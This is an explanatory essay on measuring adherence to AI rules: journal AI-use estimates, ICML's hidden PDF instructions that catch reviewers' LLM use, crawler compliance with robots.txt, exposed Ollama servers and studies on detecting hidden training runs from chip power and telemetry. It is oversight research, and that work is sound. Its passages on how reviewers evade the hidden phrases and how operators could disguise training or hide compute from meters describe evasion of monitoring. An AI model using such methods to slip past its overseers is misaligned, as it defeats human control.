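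In the logs, just 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, a concentration that a survey question about "ever" using AI can't reveal. But Sehgal and colleagues usually didn't know whether a study allowed AI, so they couldn't estimate how often workers broke the rules. They found 60 assisted submissions where the instructions prohibited AI and the researchers running the study had decided whether to pay. The researchers approved and paid for all 60, so a low rejection rate doesn't show that workers followed the rules.

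### Estimating AI use across a corpus

For published writing, researchers can estimate the share of AI text in a whole corpus, or collection of texts, without deciding who wrote any one document. They look for markers, which are words that AI models use much more often than people do. If α is the share of AI texts, and a marker appears in a share *a* of AI texts and a share *h* of human texts, then its frequency *f* in the corpus is

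f = α · a + (1 − α) · h, so α = (f − h) / (a − h).

Suppose the marker occurs in 11% of AI texts, 1% of human texts and 3% of the corpus. The AI share is then (3 − 1) / (11 − 1), or 20%. If 2% of the texts disclose AI use, at most a tenth of the estimated users disclosed it. But the marker would be a poor basis for accusing anyone, because humans wrote 27% of the texts that contain it and 89% of the AI texts don't contain it.

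Real estimates combine many words. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, used the adjectives in papers' abstracts. The method works out how probable each text's adjectives would be if AI had written it, A(xᵢ), and if a human had, H(xᵢ). It then chooses the α that maximizes

Σ log [α · A(xᵢ) + (1 − α) · H(xᵢ)].

In words, it finds the mixture of AI and human writing that best explains the vocabulary of the whole group.

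### Use and disclosure in journals

He and Bu applied this method to 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025 in 5,114 leading journals. About 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. Estimated AI use rose sharply from 2023, at about the same rate in journals with and without policies.

A full-text search of 75,172 papers published since 2023 found only 76 (0.1%) that disclosed AI help with the writing. The disclosure rate had reached 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but estimated use was then about 40 times as high, which implies AI use in roughly 17% of papers.

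About 70% of the journals had a policy, and two-thirds of the papers with a disclosure appeared in those journals. The comparison is rough because journals publish different numbers of papers, but it gives no reason to think that the policies were producing many disclosures.

The 40:1 ratio somewhat overstates non-adherence. A few journals collect declarations through a cover letter or the submission system, where a search of the published paper can't find them. Some authors may have submitted before their journal adopted a policy. He and Bu also can't distinguish text that AI wrote from text it only polished, and some policies may not require authors to declare polishing. But even if AI had only done exempt polishing in nine in ten of the papers estimated to use it, four papers would still have needed a disclosure for every one that had one.

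The ratio also treats the AI share as a share of papers, but the method estimates it for a group of abstracts as a whole. If AI had contributed a little to most papers, there would be more than 40 users per disclosure. If it had contributed to every paper, there would be over 200. I therefore trust the finding that disclosure is rare much more than the exact ratio.

### When the assumptions fail

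The method assumes that the marker's frequency in human and AI writing stays the same as in the texts used to measure it. The table shows how far the estimate in the earlier example moves when one of the researchers' assumed rates (1% and 11%) is wrong.

| What happens | True AI share | Marker's frequency in the corpus | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rates are right | 20% | 3.0% | 20% |
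| Writers delete half of the markers, or newer models use them half as often | 20% | 1.9% | 9% |
| Human writers adopt the word, doubling their rate to 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 28% |
| The group never uses AI, but its normal rate is 2% | 0% | 2.0% | 10% |

Markers can therefore come to overestimate or underestimate AI use as they age. A researcher who keeps using an old word list may report falling AI use when authors have only learned to avoid words that look suspicious. New samples of AI text help researchers account for new models but not for authors' edits, and new samples of human text are hard to find now that so many people use AI.

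The last row matters for people writing in a second language. He and Bu acknowledge that their methods may mistake non-native or formulaic technical writing for AI text. They found that AI use grew faster in non-English-speaking countries. A stable difference in style can't easily explain this, because it would also have raised the estimates from before ChatGPT's release. Such a difference could still distort comparisons of the level of AI use between countries.

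As a check, He and Bu measured excess vocabulary, meaning words that became more common than their 2021–2022 trend predicted. The monthly results had a correlation of 0.98 with their main estimates. This agreement is limited evidence because both methods rely on word frequencies, so a change in how people write could distort both. The correlation with ZeroGPT, an online AI detector, was 0.66.

A watermark, a statistical pattern that an AI service builds into its text, could provide a marker with a known frequency. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* connects watermarking to randomised response, aiming to estimate AI use in aggregate while giving individual writers plausible deniability.

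### ICML's hidden phrases

Organizers of a machine-learning conference have planted markers of their own to check peer reviewers. Conferences set different rules for reviewers' use of large language models (LLMs). ICLR requires authors and reviewers to disclose LLM use. For its 2026 conference, ICML assigned each reviewer one of two policies. Policy A banned LLMs, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish reviews.

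In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain how they enforced the ban as organizers of the conference. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any LLM to include both in its review. A human reader wouldn't normally see the instruction. The chance of drawing a particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a review was very unlikely to contain both phrases by coincidence. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was mentioning it.

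The organizers found violations in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed not to use LLMs. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. These papers belonged to 398 of the reviewers, who were reviewing in connection with their own submissions. The organizers also removed 51 reviewers (about 10% of the 506) from the reviewer pool for using LLMs in more than half of their reviews.

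Unlike the statistics on journals, this test can support an accusation against an individual reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 0.0001. Each paper had its own random phrases, so the markers also couldn't become outdated or match a reviewer's natural style.

The test is much weaker as a measure of how many reviewers broke the rule. The 795 reviews are about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews under Policy B, which allowed some LLM use. If half of all reviews fell under Policy A, for example, the detected rate among them would be about 2%.

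The test also missed violations. In trials before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could remove the phrases or paste only part of the paper into a chatbot. The method was publicly known for almost the entire review period, and the organizers think it may have caught only the most careless violators. If half of the violators avoided it and models obeyed the instruction 80% of the time for the rest, the test caught 40% of forbidden reviews, and the true total was nearly 2,000. If ICML repeats the test and finds fewer violations, fewer reviewers may have broken the rule, or more of them may have evaded the test.

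## Evidence from server logs, network scans and data centres

Some evidence of adherence is recorded on equipment that the measured party doesn't control. A website's server logs each visit by an AI developer's crawler, a model server left open to the internet responds to anyone who contacts it, and a data centre often draws power from an outside supplier. The measured party can't edit these traces, but it can make them hard to attribute or interpret.

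### Whether crawlers obey robots.txt

Website operators use a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may collect. The convention dates from 1994 and became a formal internet standard in 2022. But as *terms.txt* (2026) explains, the server doesn't enforce the file, so a crawler that ignores it still gets the page.

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) measured bots' compliance with robots.txt using logs from 36 websites run by their university. The logs recorded 3.9 million requests over 40 days in early 2025, including visits by 130 bots that identified themselves. A bot identifies itself in a line of text called the user agent, which includes the name "GPTBot" for OpenAI's training-data crawler.

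On one busy site, the researchers changed the rules every two weeks. After a version with almost no restrictions, they asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, then closed all but one section of the site, then closed everything. Eight crawlers, including Googlebot, were exempt from the two closures. The researchers computed compliance differently for each rule:

- For the delay, it is the share of gaps between a visitor's requests that lasted at least 30 seconds.
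- For the partial closure, it is the share of requests that went to the open section or to robots.txt itself.
- For the full closure, it is the share of requests that went to robots.txt, the only file still open.

Average compliance across all bots was 62% with the delay, 31% with the partial closure and 26% with the full closure. Compliance varied widely among the AI crawlers.

| Crawler | Developer | 30-second delay | One section open | Everything closed |
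|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 40% | 0% | 3% |

A crawler can have a high compliance rate without responding to the rule. ChatGPT-User left 30 seconds between requests 91% of the time, but it had done so slightly more often before the rule existed. GPTBot's rate rose significantly under all three rules, which is better evidence that it follows robots.txt.

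A low compliance rate can also mislead. Apple says in its documentation that when a robots.txt file has rules for Googlebot but none for Applebot, Applebot follows the Googlebot rules. The test file gave Googlebot almost full access, so Applebot may have followed this policy while collecting pages that the site meant to close to it.

The measure for the full closure also depends on how often a crawler rereads robots.txt. A crawler that takes nine forbidden pages scores 10% if it requests the file once and 50% if it requests the file nine times. Kim and colleagues dropped bots with fewer than five requests, which may have excluded the most compliant crawlers, because a crawler that stops after reading the ban makes very few requests. Leaving those crawlers out makes average compliance look too low.

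Two weeks is also a short test. On three other sites in the study, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers reread robots.txt at least once a week. A crawler that sends requests at a steady rate and first reads a new rule after one week would score about 50% over the two weeks, even if it followed the rule perfectly from then on.

The rule changes took place on a single site, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but other research gives the broad picture some support. In an earlier, smaller test that Kim and colleagues cite, six of seven AI crawlers obeyed robots.txt, as they had promised to. The exception was Bytespider, which had made no such promise. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) summarizes other research in which the large AI companies' crawlers generally complied, but several applications built on language models complied inconsistently.

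### Borrowed names and missing names

All of these rates rely on the user agent, which a visitor can set to anything. Suppose a developer's crawler makes 1,000 requests and obeys every rule. If impostors use its name for another 100 requests, all for forbidden pages, its measured compliance drops to 91%. If the developer instead makes 500 forbidden requests while posing as an ordinary browser, the crawler's measured compliance stays at 100%, although the developer's true rate is 67%.

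Impostors can also make overall compliance look too high. If a site gives Googlebot special access, forbidden requests from a scraper that calls itself Googlebot will look permitted.

Kim and colleagues looked for impostors by checking which network each request came from. If at least 90% of a bot's traffic came from one network, they treated traffic from any other network as suspicious. They found suspicious requests under the names of 18 bots, but these were a small share of the traffic. They flagged 33 of 9,103 requests for Googlebot and 381 of 15,132 for Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu. The university's filters had probably blocked other impostors before their requests were logged.

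This check can flag real crawlers and miss impostors. It flagged requests in the name of AhrefsBot, a marketing company's crawler, because they came from a minor network, but that network's name suggests it belongs to the same company. It would also miss an impostor who rents servers from the real crawler's cloud provider. Still, 99.76% of GPTBot's traffic came from Microsoft's network, so impostors on other networks can't explain its 31% under the partial closure.

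Undeclared crawlers are harder to find because nothing in the log connects them to a developer. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a network company that sells protection against bots, accused the AI search company Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around sites' restrictions. Perplexity denied this, saying that Cloudflare had attributed another firm's traffic to it and that fetching a page in response to a user's question isn't crawling.

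Planted text can help with the first half of that dispute. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a method similar to ICML's hidden phrases. They built 20 websites, each with ten blanks that their server filled differently for every distinct visitor. One visitor might read that Alice comes from New York, and another that she comes from Los Angeles. They then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot answered "New York", its information had probably come through the first visitor. A single match could be a lucky guess, so the researchers looked for several.

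Many of the chatbots got pages through bots that posed as ordinary browsers, and some of these bots rotated through several generic user agents. Chatbots also often repeated text that the server had shown only to search engines' crawlers. Once a site had been indexed, closing it with robots.txt or even taking it offline did little to keep its content out of the chatbots' answers. A developer's named crawler can therefore always obey robots.txt while the developer's chatbot repeats text from closed sites.

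Better logs can't settle the second half of Perplexity's reply, which is about what the norm covers. That question matters more as agents spread. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), crawling triggered by a user's action grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. Such a visit may be harmless to a site owner who wants to keep text out of training data, but an owner who wants people to read the page and see its advertisements will find it as unwelcome as a visit from any other crawler.

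In August 2026 a federal appeals court vacated a retailer's preliminary injunction against a shopping agent that worked inside customers' accounts without a user-agent string identifying it as AI. Until there is agreement on whether such agents must identify themselves, two researchers could compute very different compliance rates from the same log, depending on whether they count the agents as crawlers.

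### Model servers left open

Server logs record who visits a server. Network scans search for servers that are open to anyone. A scanner contacts addresses across the internet and records which ones respond as a particular program would. This can show whether people follow the basic security practice of keeping strangers off computers that run AI models.

Ollama is a free program for running models on one's own computer. By default it accepts requests only from that computer, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security research group SentinelLABS with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 open Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. In January, The Hacker News (2026) reported that a little over 30% of them were in China.

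The total of 175,108 servers is much larger than the number open on a typical day. The scanners saw 36% of the servers only once, while 13%, or about 23,000, accounted for nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations. If the scan recorded each open server once a day, about 25,000 were open on an average day. The total may also count some machines more than once, since 56% of the servers were on telecom networks, where a home connection's address can change.

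Even an exact count of open Ollama installations wouldn't give a rate of adherence, because a scan can't detect the private ones. 175,000 open installations would be 17.5% of a total of one million, but less than 1% of 20 million.

An open server also may not be usable. For a separate study, *Ollama Drama*, Censys sent two harmless questions to each of 10,600 exposed servers, and only about 1,500 (14%) answered at least one. The others may have been slow, had no model loaded or restricted what visitors could do. The study also found over a quarter of the servers on non-standard ports (the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections), so a scan of only the usual port would have missed them.

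SentinelLABS reports that 48% of the hosts in its study advertised tool calling, and it considers open servers with this ability the most severe risk. Advertising tool calling means only that a model on the server can produce a request to use a tool. With Ollama, the client program normally carries out the request, so a server can advertise tool calling without having any connection to files or email.

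The scan also doesn't show how often anyone exploited these servers. SentinelLABS describes how criminals could use them to write spam at the owner's expense, but counting such cases would require server logs or reports from victims. The scan found 201 hosts with standard instructions telling the model to drop its safety restrictions. This is a minimum, because many servers don't expose their instructions. Some of the 201 may also belong to people who were only experimenting.

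Uptime is a rough way to separate working systems from tests. About 5,000 hosts combined high capability with an average uptime of 87%, so they are more likely to be doing regular work than a server that appeared once. But a decoy that security researchers set up to study attackers would also stay online, and a forgotten test machine might too. Scans for agent gateways, the servers through which people send instructions to an agent, have the same problem. An open gateway can be more dangerous than an open model because the agent may already have tools attached, but a scanner can't safely check for them by sending the agent instructions.

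Public code repositories also show some of the security choices developers make. A team can store a settings file there that lists which actions its coding agent may take without asking, and anyone can count how many such files allow every shell command. The count misses personal settings that developers keep elsewhere, and developers can override the shared file when they start the agent. A permissive file also isn't always a lapse, because a team may run the agent in an isolated environment where it can do little damage. Unless researchers weight the files by how widely each project is used, an abandoned demonstration counts as much as a product with thousands of users.

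### Estimating the size of a training run

The largest AI systems leave a physical trace through their power consumption. From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. To find out whether a developer had passed such a threshold without reporting it, an outsider could start from the size of its data centre.

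Suppose a facility draws 100 megawatts for its AI chips, and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. That is enough for about 71,000 chips. If each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, then over 90 days (7.8 million seconds) they perform

71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

The facility would pass the 10²⁶ threshold after about 41 days. But if the chips achieved only 15% of their peak, the 90-day total would be about 0.8 × 10²⁶.

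The power figure is itself uncertain. Satellite images can show buildings, substations and cooling equipment, which indicate how much power a site could use but not how much it used. Observers also need to know where to look. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than hoping to spot secret data centres. Covert sites may be hard to detect, and advances in distributed training could let many smaller sites work as one. An observer who found five 20-megawatt sites would need to know whether they were working together.

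A perfect power meter still wouldn't give the number of operations. The energy that one operation costs depends on the number format, the values involved, where the data sits in memory and the chip's voltage. Power is roughly

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead,

so a little expensive computing can draw as much power as a lot of cheap computing.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computing an operator could fit into this gap while still doing the work it declared. They expressed the hidden work as a fraction of what the machine could have done in the declared number format. Using energy costs measured on Nvidia A100 chips, they found an upper bound of 1.16 on the hidden work a meter couldn't rule out. The bound can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. It combines worst cases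 that may not be able to occur together, but the researchers also found a schedule that hid at least 0.41. When they gave the inspector much more information and restricted the operator more, the bound fell to 0.059.

In the 100-megawatt example, the chips could perform about 5.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at full capacity. If the A100 fractions applied there, an operator could hide at least 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than twice the threshold. Under the strictest conditions, the operator could hide at most 0.33 × 10²⁶, too little for a reportable run. Enforcing such a threshold at this facility with power readings would therefore require cooperation that outsiders rarely get.

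Cloud providers can use a simpler measure, the chip-hours they bill to each customer. At the speeds in the example, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, so a provider can rule out most customers from their bills alone. But a customer who splits the work evenly among five providers would use only about 14 million chip-hours at each. Rahman and Tajdari point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) that catching such splitting requires every provider to recognize training on its own chips.

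### Telling training from serving

Neither megawatts nor chip-hours show whether chips trained a model or answered users' questions, but the two kinds of work produce different patterns of activity. Answering a question only requires running data forward through the model. A training step also runs backwards through the model to work out how to change its parameters, then updates them. When thousands of chips train together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls together.

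Researchers have tried to detect these patterns at several distances from the chip. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips report once a second, such as temperature, power and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and built a classifier to recognize AI training. A cloud provider could use the classifier to monitor its customers, who can't alter the readings, but an operator that owns the chips could falsify the readings unless the hardware prevented it.

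An external sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and measured the current ten million times a second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI, then tested their classifier on language models that weren't in its training data.

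Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so an operator might evade them by disguising training in a way the examples didn't include. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes a detector that learned only what the operator's permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else.

All of these methods require access to the chips or their software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, instead looked for the once-a-second rhythm in a whole facility's power supply. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they tested the method on simulated data.

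| Study | Signal | Result for undisguised training | Result for the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own readings, nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy, 3.1% false alarms | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current into one chip | At least 99.9% of five-second recordings detected | At least 99.9% of five-second recordings detected |
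| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a simulated facility | At least 96% of five-minute recordings detected, 1% false alarms | 87% of runs detected within a day |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different disguises, lengths of recording and definitions of success. They do suggest that training is easy to recognize when nobody hides it. Hiding it usually took much more time or computing. Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, and the one hardest to detect with the facility meter required 93% more computing to reach the same result in a small experiment.

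As with rare policy violations, false alarms could be a bigger obstacle than missed runs. If 1% of the workloads on a cloud service were undeclared training, only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct at Rahman and Tajdari's error rates.

Kimpson's detector seems far better in this respect. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 71,000 chips would produce about 8,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run should set off alarms on thousands of chips at once, so an inspector could ignore isolated alarms, but nobody has tested this on a cluster. The detector also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector can miss later training without any sign of failure.

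The facility meter detects training only indirectly, through a regular rhythm in power use. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a service that processes large batches of requests on a schedule could produce a similar rhythm, and that equipment installed to protect the grid could smooth the rhythm away. The meter must also take at least two readings a second, so an ordinary electricity meter that records consumption every 15 minutes would miss the pattern.

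Network traffic could offer a separate check. Chips that train a model together must exchange a lot of data, whereas a group of chips that serves text needs only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips so that they can serve users but can't efficiently train a model together. An inspector would then check the cables instead of inferring the workload, but would again need access to the site.

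The distinction between training and serving may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the signatures of training and serving may grow more alike as the two kinds of work converge. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Generating those answers is the same work as serving users, so a detector could correctly classify it as inference but miss that it was part of a training run.

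## Scoring developers from their public documents

Outsiders mostly have to rely on what a developer publishes to judge practices such as testing models for dangerous capabilities or protecting employees who report problems, because server logs and power meters can't show whether these happen. The published documents include policies, blog posts and the reports that accompany new models. Several groups of researchers have used these documents to score developers.

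A score can measure what a company has promised, how much it discloses, or what it does. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another, so readers need to know which one a score measures.

### From a commitment to a score

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the 16 companies had kept them.

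The commitments were too vague to score as written. One, for example, commits companies to "empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the text, and wrote scoring criteria for every indicator. A company earned the point for its trust and safety team if its documents identified such a team and indicated that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

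The researchers then collected, partly with an AI search tool, what the companies themselves had published up to the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently gave each company a 1 or a 0 on every indicator and recorded a quotation to support each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Companies received the point in about 53% of cases, so two scorers who awarded points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. Correcting for this gives an agreement of (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, the scorers disagreed on about seven of each company's 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Anthropic second with 80.0%, a difference of one indicator, so their order means little.

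The average score was 53%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but only the 17% in its abstract fits the companies' individual scores.) They did best, at 92%, on watermarks and other ways of marking AI-generated audio and images. Half of the companies got full marks in this category without making models that generate audio or images.

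These figures describe the first year and a half of the commitments, so they are mainly of historical interest. The zeros for weight security illustrate the continuing problem of how to score a company that publishes nothing.

### When a company publishes nothing

Wang and colleagues gave a 0 both when a company's documents fell short and when they found no documents at all. Suppose a company's public record shows that it meets 15 of 30 indicators, contradicts 5 and is silent on 10. If q is the share of the silent indicators that the company actually meets, its adherence is

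(15 + 10q) / 30.

Suppose a company's public documents show that it meets 15 of 30 indicators and fails 5, but don't address the other 10. Its score is 50% if it meets none of those 10 and 83% if it meets them all, and the documents don't contain enough information to narrow that range. Counting the 10 as failures reports only the lower end. Leaving them out gives 15/20, or 75%, but this assumes that the company meets the undocumented indicators at the same rate as the documented ones.

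The range can also show that a ranking may be wrong. A competitor that meets 18 indicators, contradicts 9 and is silent on 3 has an adherence between 60% and 70%. If silence counts as failure, it ranks above the first company, 60% to 50%, but the first company's true adherence could be as high as 83%.

Counting silence as failure is still well justified. The companies made their commitments in public, and they can raise their scores by publishing evidence. More generous rules would reward concealment. If the company in the example deleted the documents that contradict five indicators, its score would rise from 75% to 100% under a rule that leaves out indicators with no public evidence, but would not change if those indicators counted as failures.

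One objection to this scoring is that only one of the companies' eight commitments required public reporting. Wang and colleagues accept that a company could keep the others without leaving any public evidence. It may have good reasons to hide the details of its security, or lack the authority to reveal what it has shared with a government. A company can also raise its score by writing up something it has done for years, so a rising score isn't evidence of better behaviour.

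A company's silence about a practice is better evidence that the practice is absent in some cases than in others. Wang and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to publicize rewards for reporting flaws, since the aim is to attract reports. If a company never mentions such a scheme, it probably doesn't have one. Silence about a programme to detect disloyal employees is much weaker evidence, because publicity could help the people it is meant to catch. Scoring both cases by the same rule is simple but ignores this difference.

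A better scorecard would publish three counts for each company (met, contradicted and silent) and let readers work out the range. The White House scores don't allow this, because a 0 can mean several things. A 1 is also ambiguous, because a company kept its point even if it also acted against the commitment. For example, Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety organizations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

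The lower end of the range is not a guaranteed minimum, because it relies on companies describing themselves truthfully. If 3 of the 15 indicators counted as met in the example rest on false claims, adherence could be as low as 40%.

### Disclosure, promises and a mixture

A company's silence is less of a problem when the score measures disclosure itself. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, rates how much companies reveal about their main AI models, including the training data, the computing power used and what happens after release. If a company publishes nothing about its training data, that counts as a failure to disclose, whatever the company's reasons.

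The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM's score raises the average for the 13 companies in the index by about five points.

The 2025 edition assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's AI institute, reports that the 2025 edition was also the first to change the original indicators. The 18-point fall therefore doesn't show that companies became that much more secretive. Meta was in both editions and dropped from 60 to 31, so the newcomers can't explain its fall, but the new indicators might explain some of it. Rescoring the 2024 documents on the 2025 indicators would separate the effect of the new indicators from any change in what companies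 disclosed.

The index also shows that disclosure depends on a company's customers. Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reports that four companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than the rest. They averaged around five times as many points as the others on the inputs to a model, such as data and computing power. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy, in which case a high score would not be a sign of unusual care about safety.

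*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the promises in 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria borrowed from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, if the framework didn't mention it, to 100%. "We will" scored higher than "we may consider". Four researchers took part in the scoring and review, and they published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

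Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A framework combining the best provision any company had adopted for each criterion would have scored 51%, so a demanding standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. The gap was widest in governance, where the best existing provisions would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

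These scores rate the written frameworks without checking whether companies follow them, so a company that ignores an excellent document will score well, and one with careful staff but a thin document will score badly. The scores also go out of date when companies revise their frameworks, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it replaced the version that Stelling and colleagues had assessed. The researchers disclose a possible conflict of interest, since their organization, SaferAI, helped G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, write the framework that came third.

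Companies' rankings can change depending on what is scored. Meta (21%) scored higher than Google DeepMind (20%) because its framework described threats and monitoring more explicitly, while DeepMind's relied more on discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers conduct and research, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies on a combination of promises, disclosure and conduct. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall grade is the average of the six area scores.

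Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades for single areas are easier to interpret. Meta got a C- for its safety framework but a D- for current harms, an area that relies heavily on how models perform in safety tests. Alibaba Cloud got a D- for its safety framework and a C- for current harms.

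Some indicators don't measure adherence to anything the companies had agreed to. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey (four of the nine didn't), and another records whether it endorsed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The institute also keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts agreed. If four experts graded each area, for example, one who graded a company one full letter lower in every area would reduce its overall score by 0.25 on the 4.3-point scale, almost as much as OpenAI's 0.27 lead over Google DeepMind.

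The index also uses evidence that the companies didn't supply. Meta's written whistleblower policy scored reasonably well, but the experts marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A scorecard limited to company publications would have missed this. The institute still can't verify most company claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

| Scorecard | Companies | What it mainly scores | How it treats silence | Result |
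|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | Companies' disclosures about their conduct | As failure | Average 53% |
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | 13 | Disclosure | As non-disclosure, which is what it measures | Average 40 out of 100 |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 | Promises | As the absence of a promise | Median 18% |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 | A mixture of all three | Left to the experts | F to C+ |

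### Changes that developers don't announce

All four scorecards assess companies at one point in time. A company's promises can change the following month, and a reader who relies on the company's summary of the changes may not notice. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu measured how often this happens.

Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve of 12 developers' safety frameworks and traced individual commitments through 12 revisions. For each commitment in the old version, he looked for its counterpart in the new one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. He also recorded new commitments. A change counted as material if it affected a commitment's scope, trigger or strength, who had to act, what the developer would disclose, or what consequence would follow.

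He then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. He classed a change as "announced" if the developer said there that the commitment had changed and in which direction. He classed it as "partially announced" if the developer mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not the direction or substance of the change. He classed all other changes as "silent".

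Eight of the revisions came with an account. They contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. The silent revision rate is therefore

- strict: (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%
- lenient: 118 / 392 = 30%.

Google DeepMind only partly announced a change to one of its thresholds. The threshold had referred to AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. The new version dropped the number and referred only to historical rates, but the announcement described such definitions as "sharpened". Microsoft changed its reviews from every six months to every twelve, which its changelog described only as "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework. OpenAI dropped its commitment to continue enabling external research and government access, keeping only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. None of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned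 this change.

Longer accounts weren't noticeably better. Anthropic published over 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its framework, yet 58 of the 86 material changes (67%) were silent under the strict standard. A DeepMind revision had the lowest strict rate, 48%, with an account of only 358 words. Revisions whose accounts listed more separate items tended to have lower rates of silent changes, though eight revisions are too few to be confident of that.

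The 64% leaves out revisions at both extremes of disclosure. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which contained 88 material changes. Counting those as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its revisions, and Zhu left these out because nothing in them is hidden. He traced one in full and found five material changes, all marked. Two of the five would have counted as silent if judged by the written summaries alone.

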